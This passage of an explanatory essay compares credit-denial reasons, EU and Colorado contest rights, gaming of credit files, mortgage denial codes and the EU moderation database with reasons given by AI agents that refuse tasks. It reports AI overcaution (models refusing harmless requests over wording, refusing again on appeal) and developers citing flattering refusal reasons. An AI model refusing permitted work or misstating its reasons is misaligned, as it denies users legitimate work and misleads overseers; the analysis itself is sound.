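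A plan that takes a year also depends on the lender still using the same model when the year is up. Lenders retrain their models when the economy or their customers change. Some legal scholars have therefore proposed treating a counterfactual explanation as a promise, which the lender would have to honor if the applicant made the change. That would be fair to the applicant, but the lender would have to approve people by an old standard even during a recession, and might well respond by giving vaguer advice. Letting the promise expire after a set period, such as six months, seems a more reasonable compromise.

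### Rights to correct and contest

Correcting or contesting a decision requires less prediction but more legal rights. A reason helps only if the person can see the data behind it and someone is required to listen to her.

European Union law starts from the refused person's right to challenge the decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. The legal blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that she had failed an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet even though her credit score was good. CK wanted to know how that had happened.

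In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that the refused customer was entitled to an explanation. According to the summary in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable her to understand the decision and challenge it. The company has to describe the procedure and principles it applied so that she can understand which of her personal data it used, according to the news service MLex in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). It doesn't have to hand over its algorithm. If it believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against hers. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary from CDBF, stresses that the company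 can't use business secrecy to keep the information from that authority.

By this standard, "proportion of balances to credit limits too high" would probably fall short. CK would know one kind of data that counted, but not how it led the company to refuse. The arrangement for trade secrets also helps with auditing, because someone outside the company can examine the details even when the customer can't. But the process is slow. According to the judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Vienna court sent its questions to Luxembourg in February 2022, so the answers alone took three years, and few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long.

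Colorado's law is closer to the American credit notice, but adds a second look at the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, applies when an automated system materially influences a decision against someone in lending, insurance, jobs, housing, education, health care or essential government services. Within 30 days, the company must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

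The person can then request her data, correct factual mistakes and ask for a human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must consider the underlying evidence, know the principal factors behind the system's output and have the authority to override the decision. This is a clear improvement for the applicant with the wrong card limit, who can correct the $1,000 figure and ask a person to decide again. If the figures are right but misleading, she can explain that she pays her balances every month.

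The right to correction covers facts, not opinions, predictions or scores. This is sensible, since a risk score isn't true or false in the way a card limit is, but it means she can challenge a bad score only through its inputs or the human review. Terry Fischl could take his complaint about a vague reason to court himself, but she can't sue under the act because only the attorney general can enforce it.

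The statute doesn't mention principal reasons. The attorney general's staff added them in the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). The August draft borrows heavily from credit law. A company would have to give specific principal reasons, could not simply cite "internal standards or policies", and would break the rules if it couldn't explain its system's reasons accurately. That would restore in Colorado much of what the CFPB withdrew in 2025. The draft is stronger than federal law on errors, because the company would have to name each source of its data and disclose any inferences it drew. Unlike Regulation B, the draft accepts "credit score" as a specific reason. The company would also have to give the score and identify the data behind it.

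These details may change. The department issued a revised draft on October 6, and the rules were still not final when it held a hearing on October 26. The law requires the attorney general to adopt them by January 1. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". His complaint about timing is fair, since companies can't build a notice before they know what it must contain.

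The human review could become a formality if the reviewer just asks the same system again. Colorado's draft rules address this by barring reviewers from using automated decision tools, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. California's rules, which start on the same day, take a similar approach. Businesses there must generally let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. California's rules apply only when the system substantially replaces human judgment, while Colorado's also cover systems that assist it.

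### What an AI user can do with a reason

The bookkeeper whose agent won't send the invoices gets none of these rights in Colorado, because the agent hasn't decided whether she can have a loan, a job or a home. The act also excludes content moderation, and chatbots that aren't meant for such decisions and whose terms prohibit that use. If a landlord's AI agent rejected her rental application, the act would probably cover her.

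The bookkeeper will mostly want to improve her chances by changing the request and trying again. This is far easier for her than for a loan applicant, because she can retry in a minute, a failed attempt does her little harm, and the agent's rules are unlikely to change before she tries again. If the agent says "I can send these if you remove the home addresses," she can remove them at once.

Software can also check such advice before offering it. It could remove the addresses in a copy of the mailbox, rerun the request a few times and suggest the change only if it usually works. If the company bans all outside recipients, no version of the request will succeed, and the agent should tell her so that she doesn't waste an hour rewording it.

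There is less evidence on what people do with reasons than on how models respond to changed inputs. Blattner and Spiess edited figures in databases, as did Cheon and her co-authors, and neither team followed real applicants. The best evidence that reasons help people correct their applications is still testimony from the 1970s that applicants who got reasons often fixed or completed them. For AI refusals, the studies that Li and colleagues cite found that people prefer informative replies, but someone can like an explanation without getting any closer to finishing the task. A company that runs agents could learn more by comparing how often users succeed after refusals with and without a reason.

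Correction will probably be the next most common use, because language models make factual mistakes that a user can easily point out, as they did in Rastogi's experiment. If the agent refuses because it mistakes the accountant for a stranger, the bookkeeper can tell it who he is. But the agent shouldn't accept her word without checking, since a thief with access to her account would say the same thing. A credit bureau investigates a dispute before it changes a file. The agent also needs a way to check her claim, such as a list of approved contacts that the user can't edit in the conversation.

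Contesting a refusal is rarer and much harder. The bookkeeper may agree that the accountant is an outsider and that the invoices show addresses, but still think the rule shouldn't apply to a company's own accountant. If she argues with the agent, the system that refused her also decides her appeal, and Pattison and colleagues' results on blind refusal suggest it will usually refuse again. She needs the name of the rule and of a person who can make an exception, as in Colorado's human review. An employer could provide that for its own agents fairly cheaply, but a chatbot company with a billion users couldn't have a person review every refusal, so it would have to limit review to refusals that do serious harm.

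## How reasons can be gamed

Congress wanted the reasons given for a credit denial to change how applicants and lenders behave. An applicant who learned that she had too much debt would pay some of it off, and a lender that had to explain its decisions would drop its improper standards. But it is easier for the applicant to change a figure in her file without changing her finances, and for the lender to keep its standards and cite whichever true reason is safest.

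Barocas and colleagues attribute gaming by applicants to the fact that different actions can produce the same data. A lender that cites a short credit history expects an applicant to borrow a little, repay it and wait. If she can get the same entry into her file some other way, the lender's model will score it the same.

### Renting a credit history

Another way is to become an authorized user, someone who may use another person's credit card without being responsible for the bill. Since 1975, Regulation B has required lenders to report a spouse's authorized use to the credit bureaus and to consider it when the spouse applies for credit. Women had complained that lenders reported shared accounts in the husband's name alone. Lenders generally reported all authorized users without marking which were spouses, so scoring companies traditionally counted them all. The card's entire history also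 appeared in a new user's file, even if the user had just been added.

In 2007, companies began selling this benefit, a practice known as piggybacking. The customer pays a fee, and the company finds a stranger with a good payment history who will add her to a card for a share of the money. The stranger's years of on-time payments then appear in her credit file, though she never receives the card or its account number.

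Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), in *Credit Where None is Due?*, estimated how much this could help. They took 232,467 credit records from 2003 and added one excellent account to each, a card opened in 1987 with a $15,000 limit, a $1 balance and no late payments. They then rescored everyone with a model built at the Federal Reserve that ranked people from 0 to 100.

The average gain was 6.9 points. Scores for people with at most two accounts of their own rose from 44.6 to 64, and half of the subprime (high-risk) borrowers among them moved into a better risk category. Among subprime borrowers with two or more recent delinquencies, only about 8 percent moved up to the next category.

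Gaming therefore helped most with "limited credit experience," the problem that is slowest to fix honestly because applicants can do little but wait. The estimates are close to an upper limit, because few cards for rent would be that good. They also don't show that denial notices led people to piggyback, since people could have learned from general advice that old accounts raise scores.

Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, announced in 2007 that its next version, FICO 08, would ignore authorized-user accounts. Several banks objected because they relied on the score to meet their duty to consider a spouse's accounts. According to American Banker's *Authorized Users Return in a FICO Scoring Update*, they told the company they wouldn't use a version that left out authorized-user accounts. In July 2008, Fair Isaac restored the accounts and changed the formula in a way it said would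 limit the effect of tampering (Fair Isaac, 2008).

Under older versions of the FICO score, being an authorized user could raise a person's score by up to 400 points. The new version gave a much smaller boost, but a Fair Isaac vice president told American Banker that abuse was still possible because the company couldn't tell a relative from a paying stranger. He also acknowledged that the change would hold back the as many as 50 million people with a legitimate reason to share a card. VantageScore, a rival owned by the credit bureaus, had never counted authorized users, and its chief executive denied that this made lenders less compliant.

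Nobody seems to know how common piggybacking is. Avery and colleagues didn't try to count cases, and thought the way bureaus store data made counting them "difficult if not impossible". But the market continued after FICO 08. Blumenfeld (2019), in *Authorized User Marketplaces*, called buying authorized-user accounts one of the most common ways to boost a score, although his company sells fraud detection and so has a reason to stress the problem.

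A borrowed credit history can mislead lenders even when no one pays for it. Researchers at Rice University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison analyzed credit records spanning 16 years, as reported in Money (2026). Young adults who were authorized users on a relative's card had scores about 30 points higher than others their age. They were later 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt than people who had started with the same score on their own. Their scores were therefore too high, although their families had done nothing dishonest.

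Avery and colleagues, however, found that counting authorized users made predictions slightly more accurate overall. The two results are compatible. Many authorized users are spouses who share their finances, so one spouse's record probably helps predict the other's credit risk. An account holder's record is less useful for predicting the risk of a 21-year-old authorized user who has never paid a bill.

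The comparison in the newer study is a better test of gaming than motive. A change counts as honest improvement if the people who make it go on to repay as well as others with the same score. For example, an applicant might pay her cards in full every month, but her bank reports the balances a day before she pays. If she starts paying two days earlier, her reported utilization will fall although her finances haven't changed. This isn't gaming, because the new figure describes her more accurately than the old one.

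### Disputes in bulk

An applicant denied credit for late payments can dispute them with the credit bureau. Congress intended applicants to use the denial notice this way when the entries are wrong. An applicant who knows the entries are right but disputes them in the hope that the bureau will delete them is gaming the record.

In June 2026, the CFPB blamed abuse for much of the rise in credit reporting complaints, from about 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025. It named credit repair firms, social media influencers who urge followers to complain, AI tools that act for consumers, and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores. It didn't estimate how much each contributed. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that complaints on all subjects reached 6.6 million in 2025, up from 3.2 million the year before.

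Credit repair firms often use automated systems to challenge any negative entry, aiming to clog credit bureaus' investigations and get accurate entries removed, according to an expert quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*.

In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the CFPB offered no evidence of widespread abuse and no way to tell abuse from legitimate complaints. The center instead sees the volume of complaints as a sign of persistent errors and poor handling of disputes, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

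The published figures give each side some support. The three big credit bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, up about 60 percent from 1.3 million in 2024. Over the same period, complaints about credit reporting doubled to 5.8 million, by the National Consumer Law Center's count. A smaller share of complaints therefore appears to have succeeded, as we would expect if more of them were baseless. But 800,000 more complaints ended in some relief, so either the bureaus found many errors or they deleted accurate entries to avoid investigating. These totals are rough because companies used the non-monetary relief category inconsistently.

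The CFPB now requires people who open an online account to verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and tells them to dispute errors with the credit bureaus first. As with the change to FICO 08, these steps will also stop some honest people, because a false dispute can look just like a genuine one. Outsiders will find it harder to judge who is right because the CFPB has stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*).

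### Choosing the safest true reason

A lender can game its reasons without writing anything false. Shanklin and colleagues point out that Regulation B doesn't require any one method of selecting reasons. In the earlier scorecard example, length of credit history appeared in a two-reason notice under one approved comparison but not under the other.

Suppose the lender worries that citing "length of credit history" will draw attention to how few young people it approves. It can choose whichever comparison keeps this reason off most notices. The regulation forbids leaving out a principal reason, but the comparison determines which reasons are principal, and the notice doesn't state which comparison the lender used.

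A pretext is worse, because the stated reason isn't why the lender denied the applicant, even if it is true. Suppose a loan officer rejects a woman because of her religion but cites the fact that she has been in her current job for only eight months. To expose the pretext, she would need to know that he approved other people with equally short employment, and her own notice doesn't include that information.

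Her notice is also weak evidence in a more exact sense. It should raise her suspicion only if a biased lender would be more likely to send it than an honest one:

$$\text{odds of pretext after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{this reason}\mid\text{pretext})}{P(\text{this reason}\mid\text{honest denial})}$$

Suppose honest lenders cite length of employment in 20 percent of denials, and biased lenders cite it in 25 percent because it is a convenient excuse. If an applicant thought there was a 10 percent chance of a pretext before opening her denial letter, and the letter cites length of employment, she should raise her estimate to about 12 percent. If biased lenders cited each reason exactly as often as honest ones, the letter would leave her estimate at 10 percent.

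In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) make a broader argument about explanations that a program produces after a complex model has decided. When a company debugs its own model, everyone involved wants a useful explanation, but a bank explaining a denial to someone who may challenge it wants one that is hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can usually find one because it chooses the explanation tool, the tool's settings, the comparison data and the model itself.

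Their experiments show how much choice this leaves. On a public German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. For one typical person about whom two models agreed, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model worked for the other. On medical data, the explanations for a model that was 96 percent accurate were hard to distinguish from those for a model trained on random labels. A company can also go beyond choosing among plausible settings and deliberately make some explanation tools produce misleading explanations.

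Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner should ignore the company's explanations and test its decisions directly. To check whether the explanations fit the model, the examiner would need to run the model anyway, and could use that access to look for discrimination.

A company's explanation does little to clear it of wrongdoing, but the advice to ignore explanations goes too far. An applicant can't run the bank's model, and a reason at least lets her find a wrong entry in her file. An examiner who can run the model still has to choose which of its hundreds of inputs to test, and the stated reason is a sensible place to start. It also commits the bank to a claim the examiner can disprove.

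A regulator could remove some of the bank's freedom by fixing the comparison and the tool in advance. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require decision makers to at least disclose their method. The bank could still choose among equally accurate models that give different reasons. A readable scorecard would leave it less freedom. Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism doesn't apply to such models, but they knew of no research that had tested this.

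### When the user can try again

Gaming a credit file takes money or time, but the user of an AI agent can simply ask again. Suppose an agent objects to a bookkeeper's request because it would send home addresses outside the company. If she removes the addresses and asks again, she has honestly improved the request, because the addresses now stay inside the company. A thief using her account would learn from the same objection which condition was in his way, and might look for a request that only appeared to meet it.

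The second request may not reveal whether an honest or a dishonest user sent it. The small models that Xue and colleagues trained refused harmless requests because of their wording. An honest user of such a model would have to reword the request without changing its substance, and a dishonest user might do the same.

Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender that lets people explore many hypothetical changes may reveal its whole model. An agent that explains every refusal in detail runs a similar risk, and a user can collect its answers much faster than a loan applicant can collect denial letters.

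A single precise reason may also help honest users less than expected. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) examines seven rule systems and the requests they deny. Some denials had two or more reasons that the user could address without changing her goal. In six of the systems, fixing only the cited reason left at least 96 percent of these requests denied. In the seventh, the reasons all involved the user's role, so fixing one fixed the others.

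A developer could take advantage of this by giving one true reason at a time until the user gave up. It could also favor codes that make it look good. Suppose it stops its agent from moving a customer's files to a competitor's product, mainly to keep the customer. "Data protection" would sound much better than "commercial policy", and might even be partly true, since the files contain personal data. A developer that writes its own list of codes can leave "commercial policy" off.

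Evidence that developers do this would be hard to find in the replies alone, because a flattering reason can also be appropriate, as with the ethical objections to harmful prompts in Li and colleagues' study.

### Coarse reasons for users, full reasons for auditors

A company could give the user a general reason and keep the full one for an auditor. The bookkeeper would read "company privacy rule", while the auditor would see which rule applied, which invoices triggered it and whether a filter or the model had stopped the task. A thief would learn little from each attempt. The auditor could also compare thousands of refusals and notice, for instance, that the agent cited "data protection" mostly when customers tried to leave.

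This suits an auditor who is looking for patterns. If she samples a share *s* of all refusals at random, her chance of seeing at least one of *n* similar wrongful refusals is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

If a reviewer samples 1 percent of cases and 300 refusals were wrongful, she has about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one of them. But the chance that she sees the bookkeeper's case is only 1 percent. The bookkeeper knows that the recipient is the company's accountant, so she might have spotted the mistake at once if the agent had told her why it refused.

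The main objection to this arrangement is that it makes the user depend on the auditor, who may work for the developer, lack time or have other priorities. Credit applicants faced a similar problem when, within about a year, the CFPB cut back enforcement, withdrew its guidance on specific reasons and made complaints harder to file. Applicants who had received specific reasons could still check their files and dispute mistakes with the credit bureaus, while those given only a coarse reason would have had much less information to work with.

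The auditor's version has a weakness too, because the developer's software writes it. Bordt and colleagues' argument applies to confidential explanations as much as public ones, so the auditor would need to rerun requests as well as read the log.

The developer should also have to decide in advance which kinds of refusals get a coarse reason, because otherwise it could hide an embarrassing reason by claiming that the details might help attackers. Most of the refusals the bookkeeper receives would involve ordinary office rules that her employer could safely explain. For the rest, she should be able to ask the auditor to review her own case, since the audit sample might not include it.

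## What coded reasons let outsiders check

An applicant sees only her own denial notice. A bank examiner can read thousands of notices from one lender, a researcher can count codes in a public database, and a court can order a lender to hand over its files. How useful coded reasons are for auditing depends on what these outsiders can learn from many of them that no applicant could learn from one.

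In 1982, the Federal Reserve Board observed in remarks about business credit that written reasons help an examiner only if she can show that they are untruthful or that they conflict with the lender's own guidelines. Suppose a lender turns down a bakery's loan application and writes "insufficient collateral". The examiner can't tell from the code alone whether the reason is true or fits the guidelines. To check whether it is true, she needs the bakery's file, which lists the collateral it offered. To check whether it fits the guidelines, she also needs the lender's manual, which sets how much collateral a loan requires.

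A lender could pass both tests and still treat people unequally by following its guidelines strictly for some applicants and making exceptions for others. The examiner has to compare many decisions to detect this.

### Two groups with the same code

Suppose a lender gets 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and every applicant's debt payments take up 43 percent of their income. The lender considers this too high but often makes exceptions. It denies 200 people in group A and 400 in group B, and gives all 600 the code "debt ratio".

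Every notice is true, because the high ratio counted against each of these people. The codes are identical, so sorting them reveals nothing. An outsider with only the notices would see that group B received twice as many, but couldn't tell whether this was because twice as many people in group B applied. The approval records rule that out. The lender approved 800 people in group A and 600 in group B, so it denied 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B.

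That gap is far too large to be luck. The standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times 0.8}{1000}+\frac{0.4\times 0.6}{1000}}=0.02$$

or 2 percentage points, and the gap is ten times as large. With only 50 applicants in each group, the same gap would be about 2.2 standard errors, which is much weaker evidence. A small lender may not make enough decisions for anyone to be sure.

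The approvals show that there is a gap but not why. Suppose the lender makes most of its exceptions for people with large savings. Two very different patterns would produce the same totals:

| Pattern | Savings | Denied in group A | Denied in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same treatment | Large | 75 of 750 (10%) | 25 of 250 (10%) |
| Same treatment | Small | 125 of 250 (50%) | 375 of 750 (50%) |
| Unequal treatment | Large | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
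| Unequal treatment | Small | 150 of 500 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |

In the first pattern, the lender treats people with similar savings alike, and the gap arises because fewer people in group B have large savings. In the second, both groups have the same savings, but the lender is harsher to group B. An auditor can tell these patterns apart only if the records include savings for both approved and denied applicants.

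If she had savings figures only for the people the lender denied, she might even wrongly suspect it of favoring group B. When the lender applied the same standard to everyone, 38 percent of the denied applicants in group A had large savings, compared with 6 percent in group B. People in group A would therefore seem to need to be richer to get a loan.

### Mortgage denial codes

The best American data for this kind of comparison come from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, which requires many mortgage lenders to report their applications and decisions. In a 2015 rule, the CFPB made it mandatory to report denial reasons as well, starting with data collected from January 2018. Lenders can report up to four reasons per denial, choosing from eight standard reasons or selecting "other" and writing their own.

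In *Lender-reported reasons for mortgage denials don't explain racial disparities*, Horowitz, Ky and Starling (2024) analyzed these codes for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. They used a confidential version of the 2018 to 2021 data, which includes credit scores, and studied conventional 30-year loans to buy a home. An earlier analysis by the same team found that Black applicants were about twice as likely to be denied as White applicants with similar finances and loans.

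Mortgage lenders had offered the team two main explanations. One was that credit and employment histories, which the data don't include, differ by race. The other was that loan officers may give applicants of color less help with paperwork than they need. If these explanations are right, codes for these problems should be noticeably more common among denied applicants of color. The table gives the share of denials with each code and how much more or less often, in percentage points, lenders gave it to each group than to White denied applicants with similar finances.

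| Reason | Share of denials | Asian | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient collateral | 22.8% | −5.0 | −3.3 | −1.6 |
| Incomplete application | 21.2% | −0.1 | −1.8 | −2.8 |
| Other | 15.5% | +2.3 | +1.5 | +3.1 |
| Credit history | 14.6% | −2.6 | +2.8 | −2.4 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 14.1% | 0 | +2.5 | +0.6 |
| Unverifiable information | 12.4% | +4.7 | +0.7 | +3.8 |
| Insufficient cash | 11.2% | +1.3 | +0.8 | 0 |
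| Employment history | 4.9% | +1.4 | −0.6 | 0 |

The codes offer little support for the lenders' explanations. Lenders cited employment history slightly less often for Black applicants than for similar White ones, and incomplete applications were no more common in any of the three groups. The main exception was unverifiable information, which lenders cited about 36 percent more often for Asian and Latino applicants.

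These percentages are shares of denials, so they don't show how much more often lenders denied one group than the other. Suppose lenders deny 50 of 1,000 White applicants and 100 of 1,000 similar Black applicants. If credit history is the reason for 14 percent of the White denials and 17 percent of the Black ones, it accounts for 7 White denials and 17 Black ones. Black applicants are then more than twice as likely to be denied over their credit history, although the shares differ by only 3 points. But credit history accounts for only 10 of the 50 extra denials, so Horowitz and colleagues seem right that it isn't driving an outsize part of the gap, provided the codes are accurate.

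That condition matters because about 85 percent of denials had only one code. If an applicant had both a thin credit history and a low appraisal, a lender that reported only the appraisal would have made credit history look less important than it was. So how lenders choose their principal reasons affects the statistics as well as the denial letters.

The result for debt ratios comes closest to the example of the two groups. Lenders cited the ratio more often for Black denied applicants than for White ones, even after the researchers adjusted for the ratio itself. The researchers checked one innocent explanation, that lenders may worry less about debt when the mortgage payment makes up more of it, but found no large difference in that share between Black and White denied applicants. They concluded that the result "introduces more questions than it answers". It gives an examiner good reason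 to open the files, but it doesn't establish discrimination.

Horowitz and colleagues also reported results by group, not by lender. They adjusted for income, credit score, debt ratio, loan size and other factors, but apparently not for the lender. If Latino applicants more often go to lenders that often cite "unverifiable information", they will receive that code more often even if each lender treats all applicants alike. An examiner who suspects a particular lender would have to repeat the analysis with that lender's applications.

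#### What "other" means

Nearly one denial in six had the code "other". Over a quarter of the explanations that lenders wrote for it contained words such as "program", "product" or "ineligible", without identifying the program. More than 28 percent contained "requested", "credit" or "terms", often in a sentence stating only that the lender doesn't grant credit on the terms requested, which adds no information to the denial itself.

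Some of the explanations helped the researchers check a claim from lenders that applicants of color might more often be denied over their immigration status. Over 7 percent of the "other" explanations for Asian and Latino applicants contained words about immigration status, compared with a little over 1 percent for Black and White applicants. But these cases made up only about 1.2 or 1.3 percent of all Asian and Latino denials, so they couldn't explain much of the overall difference.

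Most researchers couldn't have done this analysis. In a Federal Register notice (2019), the CFPB said it would leave the free-text reasons out of the public mortgage data. An outsider can therefore count how often a lender ticks "other" but can't read what it wrote. This protects applicants, since an explanation could identify them, but it also lets a lender use "other" without much public scrutiny.

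An agency can also remove the codes easily. The CFPB made the mortgage codes mandatory under its general authority, along with 13 other items that Congress had not specifically required. It used the same authority for the small-business denial reasons, which it dropped in May 2026. The accounting firm KPMG quotes the bureau's explanation that the first rounds of collection should focus on "core data points". The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the bureau says it intends to add items over time, so the reasons may return. For mortgages, the CFPB (2026) moved in February to extend the existing collection.

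### The European Union's public database

The largest trial of a standard list of reasons is in content moderation. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes or restricts something a user posted must send the user a "statement of reasons" and submit a copy, without personal data, to a public database. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, calls this the most developed record of individual decisions with prescribed contents.

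The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists the database's fields. For each decision, a platform must enter what it did (such as removing a post, making it less visible or suspending an account), the type of content and the facts it relied on. It must state whether it acted because the content was illegal or because it broke the platform's own terms, cite the rule, and explain in its own words how the content broke it. It must also pick one category from a fixed list, such as "scams and/or fraud" or "self-harm". It can also add other categories and narrower keywords, such as "phishing".

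The front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* reports 3.7 billion statements from 365 active platforms over the latest six months, or about 21 million a day. Platforms made 42 percent of these decisions entirely by automated means. A few marketplaces supply most of the statements, according to *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly · 2023*, a website that summarizes the data. Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. Most of the statements are therefore about products, so an outsider who wants to study how platforms treat speech has to select the relevant platforms first.

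#### A catch-all that competes with other codes

The most common category in the database is "other violation of provider's terms and conditions". *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) argues that the list of categories is partly responsible for this. The optional keywords under this catch-all include nudity, age restrictions and goods that the platform doesn't allow, which overlap with other categories such as protection of minors and prohibited products. A platform that bans scams in its terms can also truthfully report a scam as either a scam or a violation of its terms, and the list has no rule for choosing between them.

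The list also lacks categories for many ordinary rules. It applies to social networks, shops, search engines and Wikipedia, but 14 of its 17 categories are kinds of harm. Platforms also enforce rules about verifying sellers or who may open an account. If a marketplace removes a listing because the seller didn't complete a form, it may have no better option than the catch-all.

To see how well the list fits, Ranucci and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort passages from the terms of 31 large services into the 17 categories. GPT-4.1 had no legal risk to avoid, but the catch-all still received 21 percent of its assignments, more than any other category. The sorting was unreliable, though. When one of the researchers labeled 75 passages by hand, she agreed with only 30 percent of the model's assignments to the specific categories and with a smaller share of those to the catch-all. The overlap in the published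 list is therefore much better evidence that the list invites vague answers than these results are.

Ranucci and colleagues also cite an estimate that over 99.8 percent of statements rely on the platform's terms instead of a law. This figure doesn't measure how often platforms give vague reasons, though the paper at times treats it as the rate for the catch-all category. The ground and the category are separate fields, so a platform can cite its terms as the ground and still choose "scams and/or fraud" as the category. An early audit, *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), likewise found that every social media platform except X cited its terms in more than 99 percent of cases. X described all the content it acted on as illegal. It had probably just reported a different set of decisions, but a reader comparing platforms by this code might conclude that X hosted far more illegal material.

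Optional fields could make the statements more specific, but platforms rarely use them. In the same audit, only Pinterest and X ever added a second category, and they did so in fewer than 0.04 percent of their statements. Only half of the platforms used keywords.

#### The same decisions, counted twice

Large platforms also publish reports with totals for their moderation decisions, so outsiders can check one record against the other. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) does this for eight platforms and 630 million statements from the second half of 2025. The table shows both counts, in millions, of decisions that platforms took on their own initiative because content broke their terms. The two counts should be about the same.

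| Platform | In the database | In the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the counts in the database and the platforms' own reports roughly agree. But YouTube reported about 176 times as many decisions as it entered in the database, and X reported almost 21 million but entered none. For decisions that followed a notice of illegal content, Snapchat entered 1.8 million in the database but reported about 3,000. It may have counted ordinary user complaints as legal notices in the database but not in its report.

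Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which count is right or why they differ. The platforms may have made errors, interpreted the rules differently or counted in different units. The method also couldn't find decisions that a platform left out of both records. But it comes close to the Board's first test, because two conflicting accounts of the same decisions can't both be accurate.

Some entries looked wrong even without a second record to compare them with. X marked nearly all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media, such as AI-generated images. It also claimed to have acted on the day the content appeared while using almost no automation, which the researchers consider implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked no database entries as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025)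 had already described a platform with this kind of mismatch.

Late entries also make audits harder. Half of X's statements arrived more than 30 days after the decision, and TikTok's typical delay was almost 18 days. A researcher studying moderation in the week before an election might have to wait until after the vote for much of the data.

#### What changed, and what is still missing

In July 2025, new EU rules introduced a standard template for the platforms' own reports, and the European Commission changed the database's categories and keywords to match. The Commission says people can now easily compare how many decisions platforms make about subjects such as scams or the protection of minors.

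The change helped auditors. Trujillo and colleagues could use software for much of the comparison between the two records, which researchers had previously done by hand. But they found that all eight platforms still had data quality problems and that the revision had left several known faults in place. They recommend clearer definitions of terms such as "partially automated", automatic checks on reports before publication, and making more of the optional fields mandatory. Ranucci and colleagues propose another mandatory field to record whether the rule concerns harm, commerce, procedure or eligibility, and a common list of codes with extra ones for each type of service. This would let a marketplace describe a seller's missing form accurately without making its other codes harder to compare.

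The database's biggest gap is that it doesn't include the content itself, and better codes wouldn't fix that. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers researchers who want the content to a separate procedure for requesting data, but that procedure has proved unreliable so far, according to work that Ranucci and colleagues cite. Without the post, outsiders can't check whether it really was a scam. The database also records only restrictions, so an outsider who sees that a platform removed 400 posts from one political party and 200 from another doesn't know how many similar posts it left up. The lender's 600 notices have the same problem.

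Appeals provide some of the missing evidence. Over two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30 percent of them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights*. The error rate for all decisions is probably much lower, since people mostly appeal when they think they have a case. Still, the platforms reversed about 50 million decisions, and an auditor would learn much from knowing which codes those decisions had carried.

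### What a useful audit requires

The lender with two groups, the mortgage data and the European database all suggest that outsiders first need records of approvals. The mortgage data include them, so researchers could calculate that Black applicants were about twice as likely to be denied. The European database has far more entries but no record of approvals, so it can't support a similar calculation.

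An auditor also needs the facts behind each decision. Here auditing conflicts most with privacy, because a file with someone's income, savings and debts could identify them even without a name. The mortgage system handles this reasonably well by publishing a reduced version of its data and letting the Federal Reserve and other agencies use the full one. The drawback is that the public has to rely on those agencies to examine the full data, as three employees of a Federal Reserve bank chose to do for the Minneapolis study.

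Codes are comparable only if everyone uses them the same way. If an applicant's pay slip is missing a page, one lender might report an incomplete application and another unverifiable information, so the two lenders would appear to have different problems even though they made the same decision. Pinterest entered "other" as the content type for all its statements and described the content in nearly all of them as a "Pin", its name for a post, which might be a picture or a video. A shared list therefore needs written definitions with examples of borderline cases, and someone has to check that different companies would choose the same code for the same case.

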